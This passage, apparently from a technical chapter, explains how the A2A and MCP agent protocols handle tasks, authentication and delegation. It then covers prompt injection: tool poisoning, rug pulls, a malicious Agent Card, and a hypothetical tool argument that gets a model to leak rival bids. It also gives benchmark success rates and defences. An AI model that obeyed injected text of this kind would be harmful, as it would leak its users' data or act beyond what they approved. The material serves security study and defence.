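The server always chooses the task's identifier. The `contextId` groups all the tasks and messages in one conversation, so a later request about the same pallet can reuse it. In MCP, the developers would have to add such an identifier themselves.

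A few minutes later, the buyer calls `GetTask` and finds a question:

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 2,
 "result": {
   "id": "task-81", "contextId": "ctx-9",
   "status": {
     "state": "TASK_STATE_INPUT_REQUIRED",
     "message": {
       "messageId": "m-2", "role": "ROLE_AGENT",
       "taskId": "task-81", "contextId": "ctx-9",
       "parts": [{"text": "How much does the pallet weigh?"}]}}}}
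```

The buyer answers with another `SendMessage` that names the same task:

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 3, "method": "SendMessage",
 "params": {
   "message": {
     "messageId": "m-3", "role": "ROLE_USER",
     "taskId": "task-81", "contextId": "ctx-9",
     "parts": [{"data": {"weightKg": 640}}]},
   "configuration": {"returnImmediately": true}}}
```

In MCP, carrier B's server would have sent a schema for the answer. Here, carrier B's agent asks in plain text, and the buyer made up the field name `weightKg`. Carrier B's agent has to understand that reply or others the buyer might send, such as "0.64 tonnes" or a question about whether to include the wrapping in the weight. A language model can probably handle all of these, but a simple program might not.

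After the truck arrives, `GetTask` returns the artifact:

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 4,
 "result": {
   "id": "task-81", "contextId": "ctx-9",
   "status": {"state": "TASK_STATE_COMPLETED"},
   "artifacts": [{
     "artifactId": "a-1", "name": "Delivery record",
     "parts": [
       {"data": {"arrived": "16:50", "dock": "north"}},
       {"url": "https://carrier-b.example/records/17.pdf",
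        "mediaType": "application/pdf"}]}]}}
```

Both the state and the record come from carrier B, so the buyer still needs its own gate scanner to confirm that the pallet is there.

A client can ask for results in a particular form, but the agent may not return them exactly that way. In one of the specification's examples, the client attaches a JSON schema to its request for a list of support tickets. The agent returns the list as a string inside a text part, not as structured data, so the client has to parse it again.

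### The nine task states

In JSON, every state's name begins with `TASK_STATE_`. The table leaves the prefix out:

| Class | State | In the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Active | `SUBMITTED` | Carrier B has received the job |
| Active | `WORKING` | Carrier B's agent is processing it |
| Interrupted | `INPUT_REQUIRED` | Carrier B needs the pallet's weight |
| Interrupted | `AUTH_REQUIRED` | Carrier B needs a credential or an approval |
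| Terminal | `COMPLETED` | The pallet has arrived |
| Terminal | `FAILED` | The truck has broken down |
| Terminal | `CANCELED` | Carrier B has stopped the job at the buyer's request |
| Terminal | `REJECTED` | Carrier B has decided not to do the job |
| Unspecified | `UNSPECIFIED` | The state is unknown |

A breakdown is easier to spot in A2A than in MCP, where a tool call that ends in a business failure still counts as `completed`. `REJECTED` also gives carrier C a standard way to turn down a job, at once or after looking into it.

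A terminal task can't be reopened. Requests that break this rule, or that name the wrong task, produce errors:

| The client tries to | Error | JSON-RPC code |
|---|---|---|
| Send a message to a terminal task | `UnsupportedOperationError` | -32004 |
| Open a stream of updates on a terminal task | `UnsupportedOperationError` | -32004 |
| Cancel a terminal task | `TaskNotCancelableError` | -32002 |
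| Use an identifier that is unknown or belongs to someone else's task | `TaskNotFoundError` | -32001 |

To have the pallet brought back the next day, the buyer starts a new task with the same `contextId` and lists `task-81` under `referenceTaskIds`. As in FIPA-ACL and MCP, a request to cancel a running job may not succeed.

### Polling, streaming and webhooks

The buyer can follow the task in three ways:

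| Method | How it works | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|
| Polling | The buyer calls `GetTask` at intervals | Simple clients, and firewalls that block incoming requests |
| Streaming | Carrier B sends each update over a connection that stays open | Short jobs, and screens that people are watching |
| Webhook | Carrier B sends an HTTP request to an address the buyer has registered | Long jobs between servers |

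As with MCP, most polling requests during the move would report no change. A stream avoids these requests but has to stay open from 15:10 to 16:50. If it breaks, the buyer can call `SubscribeToTask`, which returns the task's current state, then new updates. Messages that carrier B sent while the stream was down may be lost.

A webhook suits this job best if carrier B can reach the buyer's server over the internet. Carrier B must try to deliver each update at least once, but it may send duplicates or give up after repeated failures. The buyer's developers should therefore make sure that a second "completed" notice doesn't trigger a second payment, and that their software polls the task at 17:00 if no notice has come.

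Version 1.0 also added `ListTasks`, which helps a buyer that has lost its task identifiers. MCP dropped its equivalent request. In A2A, the server must return only the tasks that the authenticated caller is allowed to see.

### Defaults that catch developers out

A server treats a request without the `A2A-Version` header as a request for version 0.3. If carrier B supports only 1.0, it returns `VersionNotSupportedError`. The problem may be harder to notice if carrier B supports both versions, because it could answer in the old format, where a finished task has the state `completed`. A buyer that waits for `TASK_STATE_COMPLETED` would then miss that the task had finished. Many of the HTTP examples in the specification omit the header, and one combines the new method name `SendMessage` with version 0.3, so copying them is risky.

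`SendMessage` also blocks by default, so it doesn't return until the task reaches an interrupted or terminal state. The specification's general description contradicts this by requiring an immediate return, but its detailed rules make blocking the default, and Ghumare reads it that way too. Setting `returnImmediately` turns off blocking for that call only. If the buyer set it on its first message but omitted it when sending the weight, the second call would have to stay open until the pallet arrived, and a network gateway would probably cut it off before then.

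The buyer then wouldn't know whether carrier B had received its message. If it retried an initial request, carrier B might book a second truck, because A2A lets servers use the `messageId` to detect duplicates but doesn't require it. It is safer to call `ListTasks` before trying again.

Carrier B's developers can cause a similar problem if they follow the software kits' examples, which keep tasks in memory. A restart at 16:00 would then erase the record of a truck already on the road, and the buyer's next `GetTask` would return `TaskNotFoundError`. Ghumare recommends storing tasks and their webhook addresses in a database.

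### Running a Contract Net over A2A

Suppose the buyer hasn't chosen a carrier yet and uses A2A to ask all three for bids. The A2A Project's *Life of a Task* allows agents to negotiate through messages before they create a task, but A2A doesn't define messages for making or accepting an offer. The carriers could all answer differently:

- Carrier A creates a task, puts its price of 420 euros in an artifact and marks the task `COMPLETED`.
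- Carrier B creates a task in the state `INPUT_REQUIRED`, with the text "390 if the pallet is wrapped. Shall we book it?"
- Carrier C replies with a plain message that it has no truck, and creates no task.

All three answers are valid. The buyer can accept carrier B's offer by replying to the open task, but it has to start a new task to accept carrier A's because the old one is finished. The buyer's software can't determine from `COMPLETED` alone whether carrier A has moved a pallet or only quoted a price.

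The table compares the steps of FIPA's Contract Net with what A2A provides:

| Step | FIPA-ACL | A2A |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for bids | `cfp` | Content of a message |
| Set a deadline for bids | `reply-by` | Content of a message |
| Make an offer | `propose` | Content of a message or an artifact |
| Decline to bid | `refuse` | `REJECTED`, or content of a message |
| Accept an offer | `accept-proposal` | Content of a message |
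| Turn an offer down | `reject-proposal` | Content of a message, or `CancelTask` if a task is open |
| Report that work is under way | Not part of the protocol | `WORKING` |
| Report that the job is done | `inform` | `COMPLETED` |
| Report a breakdown | `failure` | `FAILED` |

A2A formally defines the state of the work, but leaves offers, acceptances and promises to the content. The `WORKING` state doesn't show that carrier B has accepted the job, because its agent may still be calculating a price. An auditor could write a simple program to list the failed tasks, but would need to interpret the text to find out whether carrier B had promised delivery by 17:00. A2A also has no equivalent of FIPA's rule that a proposal binds the carrier that makes it.

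The companies could fill this gap with an *extension*, a set of extra rules identified by a web address. For example, the extension could define metadata fields that mark a message as an offer or an acceptance, and each carrier could mark the extension as required in its Agent Card. The extension would restore something like FIPA's performatives, but only among companies that had adopted it.

A2A only partly solves the problem of the carrier that wants to improve its offer. If its task is still open, carrier B can send "now 370" as an update through a stream or webhook. Otherwise, it has to wait for the buyer to make contact, as in MCP, unless the buyer also runs an A2A server.

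### From Google to the Agentic AI Foundation

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 April 2025 | Google announces A2A |
| June 2025 | Google donates it to the Linux Foundation, with Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow as founding members |
| August 2025 | IBM's competing Agent Communication Protocol merges into A2A |
| 12 March 2026 | Version 1.0, the first stable version |
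| 17 August 2026 | A2A moves to the Agentic AI Foundation, which also hosts MCP |

The last move keeps A2A within the Linux Foundation, which hosts the Agentic AI Foundation. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) described the move as a way to make it easier to combine agents and tools from different providers. MCP and A2A remain separate protocols, so carrier B still needs a server for each if it wants to serve both kinds of client.

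Version 1.0 broke programs written for 0.3. It replaced the card's single address with the list of interfaces, renamed the methods and states, and changed how messages mark their parts. Ghumare notes that the JavaScript kit reached its own version 1.0 only on 22 July 2026, four months after the specification. Corti's *What is the A2A Protocol* states that the company's service implements 0.3, not 1.0. A carrier can serve both old and new clients by listing an interface for each version in its card.

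Version 1.0 still appears to be current. MuleSoft's *A2A Connector Release Notes* list 1.0.0 as the protocol version for a release of 2 November 2026. Higher numbers can refer to the software kits, such as the A2A Project's Go kit, which has reached 2.5.0.

### Supporters and users

The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reported more than 150 supporting organisations in April 2026. In the same month, Google put the number of supporting technology companies at over 100. Both figures count declared supporters, which may not use A2A for any of their agents.

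The Agentic AI Foundation reports that Huawei uses A2A as the protocol between its phone assistant, Celia, and agents inside apps, and that Tencent's WeChat is among the first large apps to connect to such assistants. It also says Google, Microsoft and Amazon let customers build or host A2A agents on their cloud platforms. These examples are more informative than the list of supporters, but they come from the body that hosts the protocol and include no traffic figures.

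Rijo (2026), in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, reports much weaker adoption, with only 5 of 22 AI firms using A2A. The group is small, and we can infer little from it about phone makers or hauliers, but it suggests that many AI companies have not adopted the protocol.

Engineers at Eon, a cloud data platform, give a more detailed account in the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*. They adopted A2A when three specialist agents had to move out of their assistant's main process. Using it saved them from designing a separate interface for each agent. A2A did not carry the identity of the person asking, or enough information about sources for a second person to check an answer. Three more problems then appeared in production, but the team would choose A2A again.

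## Establishing who is speaking and what they may do

At 16:30 the buyer receives a message in carrier B's name: "Haulier D is bringing pallet 17. Please open the gate for its truck." Before opening the gate, the buyer has to check whether carrier B sent the message, whether anyone changed it on the way, and whether carrier B may send another company's truck. A message can pass all three checks and still contain text that hijacks the model reading it, which requires other defences.

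### Who sent the message

In FIPA-ACL, anyone who can reach the buyer can put carrier B's name in the `sender` field. FIPA published a document on agent security management in 1998, but the standards it adopted in December 2002 did not include one for security.

JADE's security add-on, JADE-S, fills part of this gap. Each agent belongs to a user who has logged in, and agents can sign their messages. The sender computes a signature from the message and a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. But JADE-S is part of JADE, so the signature doesn't help a buyer whose platform can't read it.

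A learned signal identifies nobody, because a 0 from an attacker's radio looks the same as a 0 from the scout. Keeping the code secret offers little protection either, since an outsider could work it out by watching a few trips. If the scout has a private wire to the truck, the wiring identifies it. Over radio, the engineer has to put the signal inside something longer:

```
frame = scout-1 | truck-7 | counter 4182 | signal 0
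tag   = MAC(shared key, frame)
```

A message authentication code (MAC) is a checksum that only someone with the key can compute. The truck rejects any frame with a wrong tag or an old counter, so an attacker can't record a genuine 0 and replay it later. However, this protection uses far more bandwidth than the one-bit signal.

MCP and A2A rely on web security. When the buyer connects over HTTPS, carrier B's server presents a certificate showing that it controls `carrier-b.example`. The buyer still has to know that this is the right domain, because an impostor can get a valid certificate for a similar name.

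The buyer also has to identify itself to carrier B. *A2A Protocol*, an unofficial summary, quotes a rule that A2A servers must authenticate every request as their Agent Card requires. The credentials travel in HTTP headers, outside the A2A message. Carrier B can ask for an API key, for example, or for mutual TLS, in which both sides present certificates.

### Getting a token in MCP

MCP uses OAuth, a web standard that lets a person give a program limited access to a service without sharing a password. The program receives an *access token*, a string it attaches to its requests. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes OAuth optional, and servers on the same machine as the program should get their credentials from their environment instead.

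Suppose the buyer's client calls `get_quote` without a token. Carrier B's server refuses, and its reply tells the client where to start:

```http
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer resource_metadata="https://carrier-b.example/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource", scope="quotes"
```

1. The client fetches the file at that address. It names carrier B's *authorization server*, which issues the tokens and may belong to another company.
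2. The client fetches the authorization server's description and records its *issuer*, the web address that identifies it.
3. The client identifies itself. The recommended way is to use a web address as its ID, where its developer publishes details such as the addresses to which the server may send people back.
4. The client makes up a secret and opens the warehouse manager's browser at the authorization server. Its request contains a hash of the secret and names carrier B's MCP server as the place where it will use the token.
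5. The manager approves. The authorization server sends the browser back to the client with a code and, in a field called `iss`, its own issuer address.
6. The client checks `iss`, then exchanges the code and the secret for a token. Someone who had stolen only the code couldn't do this.
7. The client repeats its call with the token, and attaches the token to every later request.

Carrier B's server must also check that the token was meant for it. Otherwise, if carriers A and B shared an authorization server, carrier A could take the token the buyer sends it and use it at carrier B. According to WorkOS (2026), clients have had to name the intended server since June 2025, but many implementations still omit both the name and the server's check.

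Anyone who steals a token can use it until it expires, so authorization servers should issue short-lived ones. The token also doesn't necessarily show which agent made the call. If the buyer's software runs five agents that share a token, carrier B sees the same approved client each time.

### The issuer checks added in 2026

A buyer that deals with three carriers may deal with three authorization servers, and a malicious one could carry out a *mix-up attack*. Suppose an attacker runs carrier A's server. When the client tries to sign in there, the attacker redirects the browser to carrier B's honest server, and the manager approves. The client treats the resulting code as if carrier A's server had issued it, so it sends the code and the client's secret there. The attacker can then exchange them for a token at carrier B.

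As Duende Software's *Hardening OAuth in MCP release candidate* (2026) explains, an existing OAuth standard introduced the `iss` field to stop this attack. MCP's July 2026 version requires clients to check it as follows:

| The server's description promises `iss` | The response contains `iss` | What the client must do |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Compare it with the recorded issuer |
| Yes | No | Reject the response |
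| No | Yes | Compare it with the recorded issuer |
| No | No | Continue |

In the attack, the client has read the description of the attacker's server, where the attacker can leave out any commitment to send `iss`. The client is therefore safe only if carrier B's honest server includes `iss` in its response. The July version of the specification recommends this but does not require it, though it states that a later revision is expected to require it.

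The same version ties a client's credentials to the authorization server that issued them. Suppose carrier B's metadata changes to name a different authorization server. Carrier B may have changed providers, or an attacker may have altered the metadata. A client that reused its old password-like credentials could send them to the attacker, so it must now register again instead. If someone set up the credentials in advance, the Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* recommends that the client report an error.

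Tabata's *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (2026) counts six such refinements and notes that all apply established OAuth practice. Tigera's *MCP's Auth Hardening* agrees that they fix real failures but argues that they mainly improve how a client authenticates to a server. According to Tigera, the specification still does not cover the identity of individual agents, permission for each request, or delegation.

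### Whether anyone changed it

HTTPS protects MCP and A2A messages between the two machines on a connection. If carrier B's traffic passes through a gateway that decrypts it, the gateway could still change the message. FIPA's message format has no integrity check, but JADE-S can sign or encrypt the whole ACL message. The scout's tag covers both the signal and the sender's name. Training the scout on a noisy channel doesn't replace the tag, because an attacker can choose which bits to flip.

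A2A also lets carrier B sign its Agent Card, so that the buyer can check a copy from a catalogue or cache. Carrier B's developers sign it in three steps:

1. They leave out any existing signatures and remove fields that contain only default values.
2. They write the rest in a standard form, with the keys in a fixed order and no extra spaces, so that both sides work from identical bytes.
3. They sign those bytes with a private key and add the signature to the card. Its header says which key they used and can say where to find the public half.

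The buyer repeats the first two steps and checks the signature with the public key. If someone has changed carrier B's address in the card, the bytes differ and the check fails. AG2's *Card Signing* lists what a forger could do without this check, including redirecting calls to another host or removing a requirement to authenticate.

Signing a card and checking its signature are both optional, so an attacker can strip the signature, and the buyer will notice only if it refuses unsigned cards from carrier B. Small differences between programs can also make a genuine card fail the check. At least one verifier rejected correctly signed cards because it put the default fields back before checking them.

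A valid signature shows that the holder of a certain key signed this exact card. An attacker could write a card for "Carrier B haulage agent", sign it with a new key and publish that key on its own website, and the signature would be valid. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* therefore recommends a policy on which signers to accept, where to get their keys and what to do when a key is revoked. The buyer could accept only the key named in its contract with carrier B. Even then, the signature proves only that carrier B claims to move pallets the same day, and that claim may be false.

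MCP has no comparable signature linking a tool to its provider. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) describes a company that uses an approved payment service through MCP. A malicious server offers a tool with the same name and returns convincing "approved" messages. A client that chooses between the tools by name and description may send the payment request to the malicious server. The host can remove the ambiguity by prefixing each tool's name with the name of its user-approved server, but MCP does not require this.

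### Whether the sender may do it

FIPA's management standard lets an agent refuse a request because the sender is not authorised, but it doesn't set the rules for deciding who is authorised. JADE-S adds a policy file with permissions for platform actions, such as creating or killing an agent. The buyer's developers still have to write the rule about whose trucks may come through the gate.

A learned signal can't express permission. The truck's network turns a 0 into a left turn whether or not the sender was entitled to send it. The engineer has to enforce the limits in a separate controller, which could block signals from other yards' scouts and stop the truck at a lowered barrier.

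In MCP, a token can carry *scopes*, which are named permissions. If the buyer's token covers only `quotes` and its client calls `book_move`, carrier B's server should return a 403 error and name the missing scope, perhaps `bookings`. The client then requests a new token for both scopes, so that it keeps `quotes`, and the manager may have to approve again.

Scopes are usually broad. A `bookings` scope could cover one pallet or a hundred, so a spending limit of 390 euros needs a separate check. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* suggests storing a record such as a quote under both its own ID and the authenticated user's ID, to stop one customer from using another's quote.

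In A2A, carrier B's server decides what each caller may do. If carrier B itself lacks a permission, such as a gate pass, it can set the task to `AUTH_REQUIRED`, which only notifies the buyer that something is missing. The warehouse's gate system still has to issue the pass, and it should do so only after someone with the authority to approve the visit has approved it. A reply of "approved" from the buyer's model does not give carrier B a pass. The buyer's developers should also stop the model from putting passwords in its replies, because agents may store or forward their messages.

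### The confused deputy

A *confused deputy* is a program that has legitimate authority and is tricked into using it for the wrong party. Suppose a haulage broker runs an MCP server that books trucks through carrier B. The broker uses the same client ID at carrier B's authorization server for all its customers, but lets any program register with the broker itself. An attacker could then proceed as follows:

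1. The warehouse manager approves the broker's access to carrier B in the normal way. Carrier B's authorization server stores a cookie in the manager's browser to remember this.
2. The attacker registers a program with the broker and gives `attacker.example` as its return address.
3. The attacker sends the manager a link that starts the approval process for this program.
4. The manager clicks it. Carrier B's server recognises the cookie and the broker's usual ID, so it skips the approval page.
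5. The broker receives carrier B's code, creates a code of its own and sends that to `attacker.example`.
6. The attacker exchanges it for a token and books trucks in the manager's name.

Carrier B identified the broker correctly, and the manager had approved the broker, but nobody asked the manager to approve the attacker's program. MCP therefore requires the broker to show its own approval page for each new program before the broker contacts carrier B. The page must name the program, the permissions it requests and its return address.

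The July 2026 version deprecates the registration method this attack uses, but servers may still support it for older systems. Brokers that support it still need the approval page.

### From the buyer to a subcontractor

Carrier B now wants haulier D to bring the pallet. The simplest method would be to forward the token that the buyer's gate system gave carrier B. Haulier D could then do everything carrier B can, and the gate system would record haulier D's truck as carrier B's.

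MCP forbids a server to pass on a token it has received from a client. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), a server that calls another service needs a separate token, issued by that service's own authorization server. The separate token keeps the identities apart, but it doesn't show that the buyer agreed to the subcontract.

Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *AgentRFC*, state a further rule, that nobody should be able to pass on more rights than they have. For the warehouse it would look like this:

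```
rights(haulier D) ⊆ rights(carrier B) ⊆ rights(buyer)
```

If carrier B is allowed to enter the gate once before 17:00 to deliver pallet 17, it could give haulier D that right or a narrower one, but not access for the whole evening. Zheng and Zhang found nothing in A2A that enforces this limit. The buyer may not learn that haulier D exists, because carrier B's agent is opaque.

The safest approach is for the gate system to check that the contract allows carrier B to subcontract, then issue haulier D its own short-lived pass. Token exchange, an OAuth extension, can record both the acting party and the party it acts for in one token. MCP's core authorization rules don't include it, so the companies would have to agree to use it. They would also need to decide what happens to haulier D's pass if the buyer cancels carrier B's job.

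### What analyses of the protocols found

Zheng and Zhang checked five protocols, including MCP and A2A, against 11 security principles. They extracted the rules from each protocol's documents (37 for MCP) and turned them into formal models. Software then explored every state that a small system of two or three agents and two capabilities could reach. Each model separated normal protocol steps from accidents, such as an expired token, and from an attacker's actions.

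Zheng and Zhang found 33 violations. Some are of principles that they consider necessary but the protocol never promised to meet, so the total is not a count of bugs. For example, they count A2A's lack of limits on delegation as a violation.

They also modelled five ways of combining protocols, and 20 of 21 security properties failed. Suppose carrier B offers the same booking through MCP, where its server sends the prompt "Confirm 390 euros?", and through A2A, where its agent sends no prompt. A program that connects the two could send the booking through A2A and skip the prompt. None of the protocols sets security rules for such a program, so the models allowed it to act insecurely. The result shows that the specifications don't prevent these failures, but it doesn't measure how often real systems have them.

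Zheng and Zhang also ran 42 tests on real software and report confirmed violations, but they have held back most details while they notify the developers. They used the first version of MCP, from November 2024, as their reference. One of their principles requires credentials to expire when a session closes, which no longer fits MCP because it has dropped sessions.

Anbiaee and colleagues compared MCP and A2A with Agora, a protocol in which agents negotiate how they will communicate, and ANP, which gives each agent an identity that others can verify cryptographically. The researchers rated 12 weaknesses from 1 to 3 for likelihood and for impact, then multiplied the two scores, treating a product of 6 or 9 as high risk. The ratings are expert judgements based on the protocols' designs, not on recorded attacks.

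MCP and Agora rated high for overall risk during operation, and A2A rated moderate. ANP did best at the setup stage because of its verifiable identities. All four had medium to high risk during updates and maintenance, partly because old permissions can survive an update.

Some of these ratings need correcting. Developers can sign A2A's cards, and version 1.0 added a standard way to check the signatures, but Anbiaee and colleagues treat the cards as unsigned. Under MCP's design principles, the host should not share an agent's whole context with every tool, but they rate MCP as if this happened.

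The table separates flaws in the specifications from mistakes by developers:

| Flaw | Where it lies | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| MCP had no authentication | Specification | OAuth added in March 2025, still optional |
| An MCP client can confuse two authorization servers | Specification | Clients must check `iss`, but servers need not send it |
| An MCP server accepts a token meant for another service | Implementation | Forbidden by the specification |
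| A broker skips the approval page for a new program | Implementation | Forbidden by the specification |
| Nothing binds an MCP tool to its provider | Specification | Open |
| A2A cards had no standard signature check | Specification | Added in version 1.0, still optional |
| A verifier rejects correctly signed A2A cards | Implementation | Depends on the software |
| A2A doesn't limit what an agent passes on | Specification | Open |

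*Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Kang and Diponegoro, 2026) examines authority that several agents hold jointly. For example, the warehouse might let a subcontractor in only if its finance, safety and dispatch agents vote on it. The paper checks five protocols for six features that such a decision might need: membership, structured debate, voting, a record of dissent, escalation to a person and an audit trail. Each feature could score up to two points, for a maximum of 12. MCP and A2A scored 1 each, and no protocol scored more than 2. None had voting, a record of dissent or a rule for escalation.

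These scores are low partly because the protocols were built for other purposes. The three agents can send their votes as ordinary A2A messages, but the developers have to decide who may vote, how many votes are enough and when a person takes over. They could publish those rules as an A2A extension for others to reuse, though Kang and Diponegoro found that nobody had yet proposed one.

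## Protecting an agent from harmful messages

The message about haulier D can do harm even if it really comes from carrier B, nobody has changed it, and carrier B is allowed to use a subcontractor. The kind of harm depends on the receiver.

A FIPA agent can act on false information. If carrier B falsely informs the buyer that pallet 17 has arrived, and the buyer is programmed to pay on arrival, it will pay. But the sender can trigger only the reactions that the buyer's developers wrote. A sentence in the content field asking for the other carriers' bids has no effect unless the buyer's code handles such requests.

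A trained policy has no list of permitted reactions. The truck's network produces an action for any input, including inputs that did not appear in training, and nobody knows in advance how it will react to an unusual signal.

A language model receives its developer's instructions, the user's request, the tool descriptions and the carriers' replies as one long text, and it cannot reliably tell which parts to follow. *Prompt injection* is text in a model's input that the model wrongly treats as instructions. For example, if a carrier's reply contains an instruction addressed to the model, the model may carry it out using whatever tools it has.

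### Where the text gets in

With MCP and A2A, text from outsiders reaches the buyer's model in four main ways:

- A tool's description can contain instructions, which is called *tool poisoning*. The model reads all the descriptions before it picks a tool, so a poisoned description can change how it uses a different, honest tool.
- A server can change a tool after the user has approved it, which security researchers call a *rug pull*.
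- The result of a tool call, or a message from another agent, can contain injected text. The server itself may be honest and simply pass on a web page or an email that an attacker wrote.
- An A2A Agent Card has free-text fields that a model may read while it is still choosing a carrier.

An attacker can do all of this without breaking a protocol rule. *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (2026) cites work by Kim and colleagues, who showed that an outside agent can talk a model into using an internal MCP tool for a sensitive operation. In the warehouse, carrier B's agent would send an ordinary A2A message, and the buyer's model would respond by calling the gate system.

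### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

An injected instruction is most dangerous when the agent can access private data, reads untrusted content and can send information out. The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination the *lethal trifecta*. The MCP project's blog describes a demonstration in which researchers combined a malicious calendar entry, an MCP calendar server and a tool that runs code.

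The buyer has all three as soon as it requests quotes. It has access to its budget and the rival bids, it reads text that the carriers wrote, and every call to a carrier's server sends data to that carrier. Suppose carrier C's tool has an optional argument called `market_reference`, whose description encourages the model to enter the lowest price so far. Carrier C could then learn carrier B's 390 euros without breaking into anything.

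Reviewers who approve each tool separately can miss the risk, because it comes from the combination of tools. For example, a tool that reads the bids is harmless unless the same model can also call a carrier.

### How often attacks succeed

In July 2026, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, tried 45 attack scenarios on 18 models. They ran each model in 12 setups, 11 of them built on different agent frameworks, the software that connects a model to its tools. The agent had an ordinary job to do and access to a file with a planted secret. Overall, 22.9% of the attacks succeeded, but the models differed greatly:

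| Model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44.0% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

An attack counted as successful if the agent made the call the attacker wanted. The secret reached the attacker's server in only 255 of the 2,113 successful attacks, partly because many of the malicious tools were stand-ins that recorded the call but sent nothing.

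The low rates at the top of the table may not hold against a determined attacker. All the scenarios build on published techniques, which may have been in the models' training data, and the attacker did not adapt to the model. In four of its ten failures, Claude Sonnet 5 identified the text as a prompt injection but still followed it.

*COPEX* (Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher average rate of 64.4% across nine models and 25 types of attack. Its test includes attacks that no model could resist. Redirecting the connection to another server worked every time, because the model never sees the connection. Claude Opus 4.7 followed none of the prompt injections placed in the user's task or in files, yet its overall rate was 44.3%. GPT-5.5 followed the injected text in files every time.

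On average, attacks using crafted tool results succeeded in 61.5% of the COPEX trials, and attacks using tools that changed their behaviour after approval succeeded in 56.3%. A language model judged success for 15 of the 25 attack types. A second model scored the same trials, and its scores matched the first model's in 84.2% of them.

Earlier results look worse, but they don't establish a trend. According to Shaikh and Montaruli, the MCPTox benchmark (2025) found attack success rates of up to 72.8% using 45 real MCP servers. It counted the calls that models attempted, whether or not anything ran. *When the Manual Lies* (2026) tested older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, and its code-injection attacks succeeded 70% to 100% of the time. The agents also completed the user's task in at least 96% of those runs, so the user would have had little reason to suspect anything.

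*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) compares model generations more directly, using WebMCP, a related way for web pages to offer tools. Newer models resisted some deceptive descriptions better, with attack success rates falling by up to 18 percentage points. Attacks on the way WebMCP registers tools still succeeded 94% to 100% of the time, because they exploit a flaw in the surrounding software that a better model can't fix.

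### One malicious card among 310

*We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) searched 36.1 million web domains for Agent Cards and found 310 valid ones. Two reviewers judged 282 of them benign, 27 suspicious and one malicious.

The malicious card was live on emc2ai.io. Its description mixed ordinary marketing claims with an instruction to put this agent first when recommending cryptocurrency agents. It contained none of the usual signs of an injection, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions. The survey found the card but did not show that any agent obeyed it. Signing the card would not have helped, because the text came from the card's real owner.

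Tool poisoning also works on real products. Shaikh and Montaruli cite the security company Invariant Labs, which showed in an April 2025 demonstration that hidden instructions in tool descriptions could make Claude Desktop and the code editor Cursor leak data.

### Reviewing and pinning descriptions

The buyer's developers can review each tool before the model sees it, and *pin* the version they approved:

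1. A person reads the tool's name, description and schemas.
2. The host stores a hash of them, which is a short fingerprint that changes if the text changes.
3. Whenever the host fetches the tool list, it computes the hash again.
4. If the hash differs, the host disables the tool until someone has reviewed the new text.

Shaikh and Montaruli propose pinning but did not test it. A reviewer has to spend time checking every change to a tool's description, and the buyer can't use the tool until the reviewer approves it, even if the carrier only corrected a spelling mistake. Pinning also can't detect that carrier B has changed the program behind a tool if the description stays the same.

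They did test an automatic scanner that looks for instruction-like wording, encoded text and unusual length. It caught 20 of their 45 scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions. Six of those nine only recommended another tool on the same server, which is useful advice for a model.

None of the frameworks deliberately checked descriptions. Pydantic AI's attack rate, 16.6%, was lower than most because it refuses to register two tools with the same name. With Pydantic AI, the buyer would have to add prefixes to the names of the carriers' `get_quote` tools.

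Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four organisations, all of which rejected them. The maintainers of MCP's development kit replied that the host should review tool calls, and LangChain replied that its library is meant to pass the text on unchanged. In practice, this leaves the buyer's developers to protect the agent.

### Scanning what the model reads

A second model can screen text before the main one receives it. Birhan and colleagues used a model to check both the user's task and everything that tools supplied. Across eight types of attack, this reduced the attacks' average success rate from 80.6% to 41.2%. They ran each variant only once, and the scanner checked a tool's description only at registration, so it would miss a later change. The success rate also doesn't account for false alarms, since a scanner that blocked every task would reduce it to zero.

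Guirao Aguilera and colleagues measured both detection and false alarms for a filter that checks Agent Cards. With GPT-5.5 as the judge, the filter caught 25 of the 28 suspicious or malicious cards and wrongly flagged 14 of the 282 benign ones. With Claude Haiku 4.5, it caught all 28 but flagged nearly half of the benign cards. A buyer using the second judge would reject many honest carriers or need a person to review the flagged cards.

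These results all come from the scanners' developers. An attacker who knows which scanner the buyer uses can rewrite the text until it passes.

### Limiting what a deceived agent can do

Since no filter catches everything, the buyer's developers should assume that the model will sometimes follow a bad instruction.

*Least privilege* means giving the agent only the access that its current job needs. While it collects quotes, its token should cover `quotes` and not `bookings`, and it shouldn't have the gate tool at all. It then can't open the gate, even if a carrier's text includes an instruction to do so. This takes more setup, plus another approval when the job moves on to booking.

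Shaikh and Montaruli found that only 4.6% of attacks succeeded in the framework AG2, mainly because AG2 rarely completed the outgoing calls that the poisoned text requested. This is some accidental evidence for limiting what an agent can execute. But they didn't measure how well agents did ordinary tasks without an attack, so AG2 might also have blocked useful calls.

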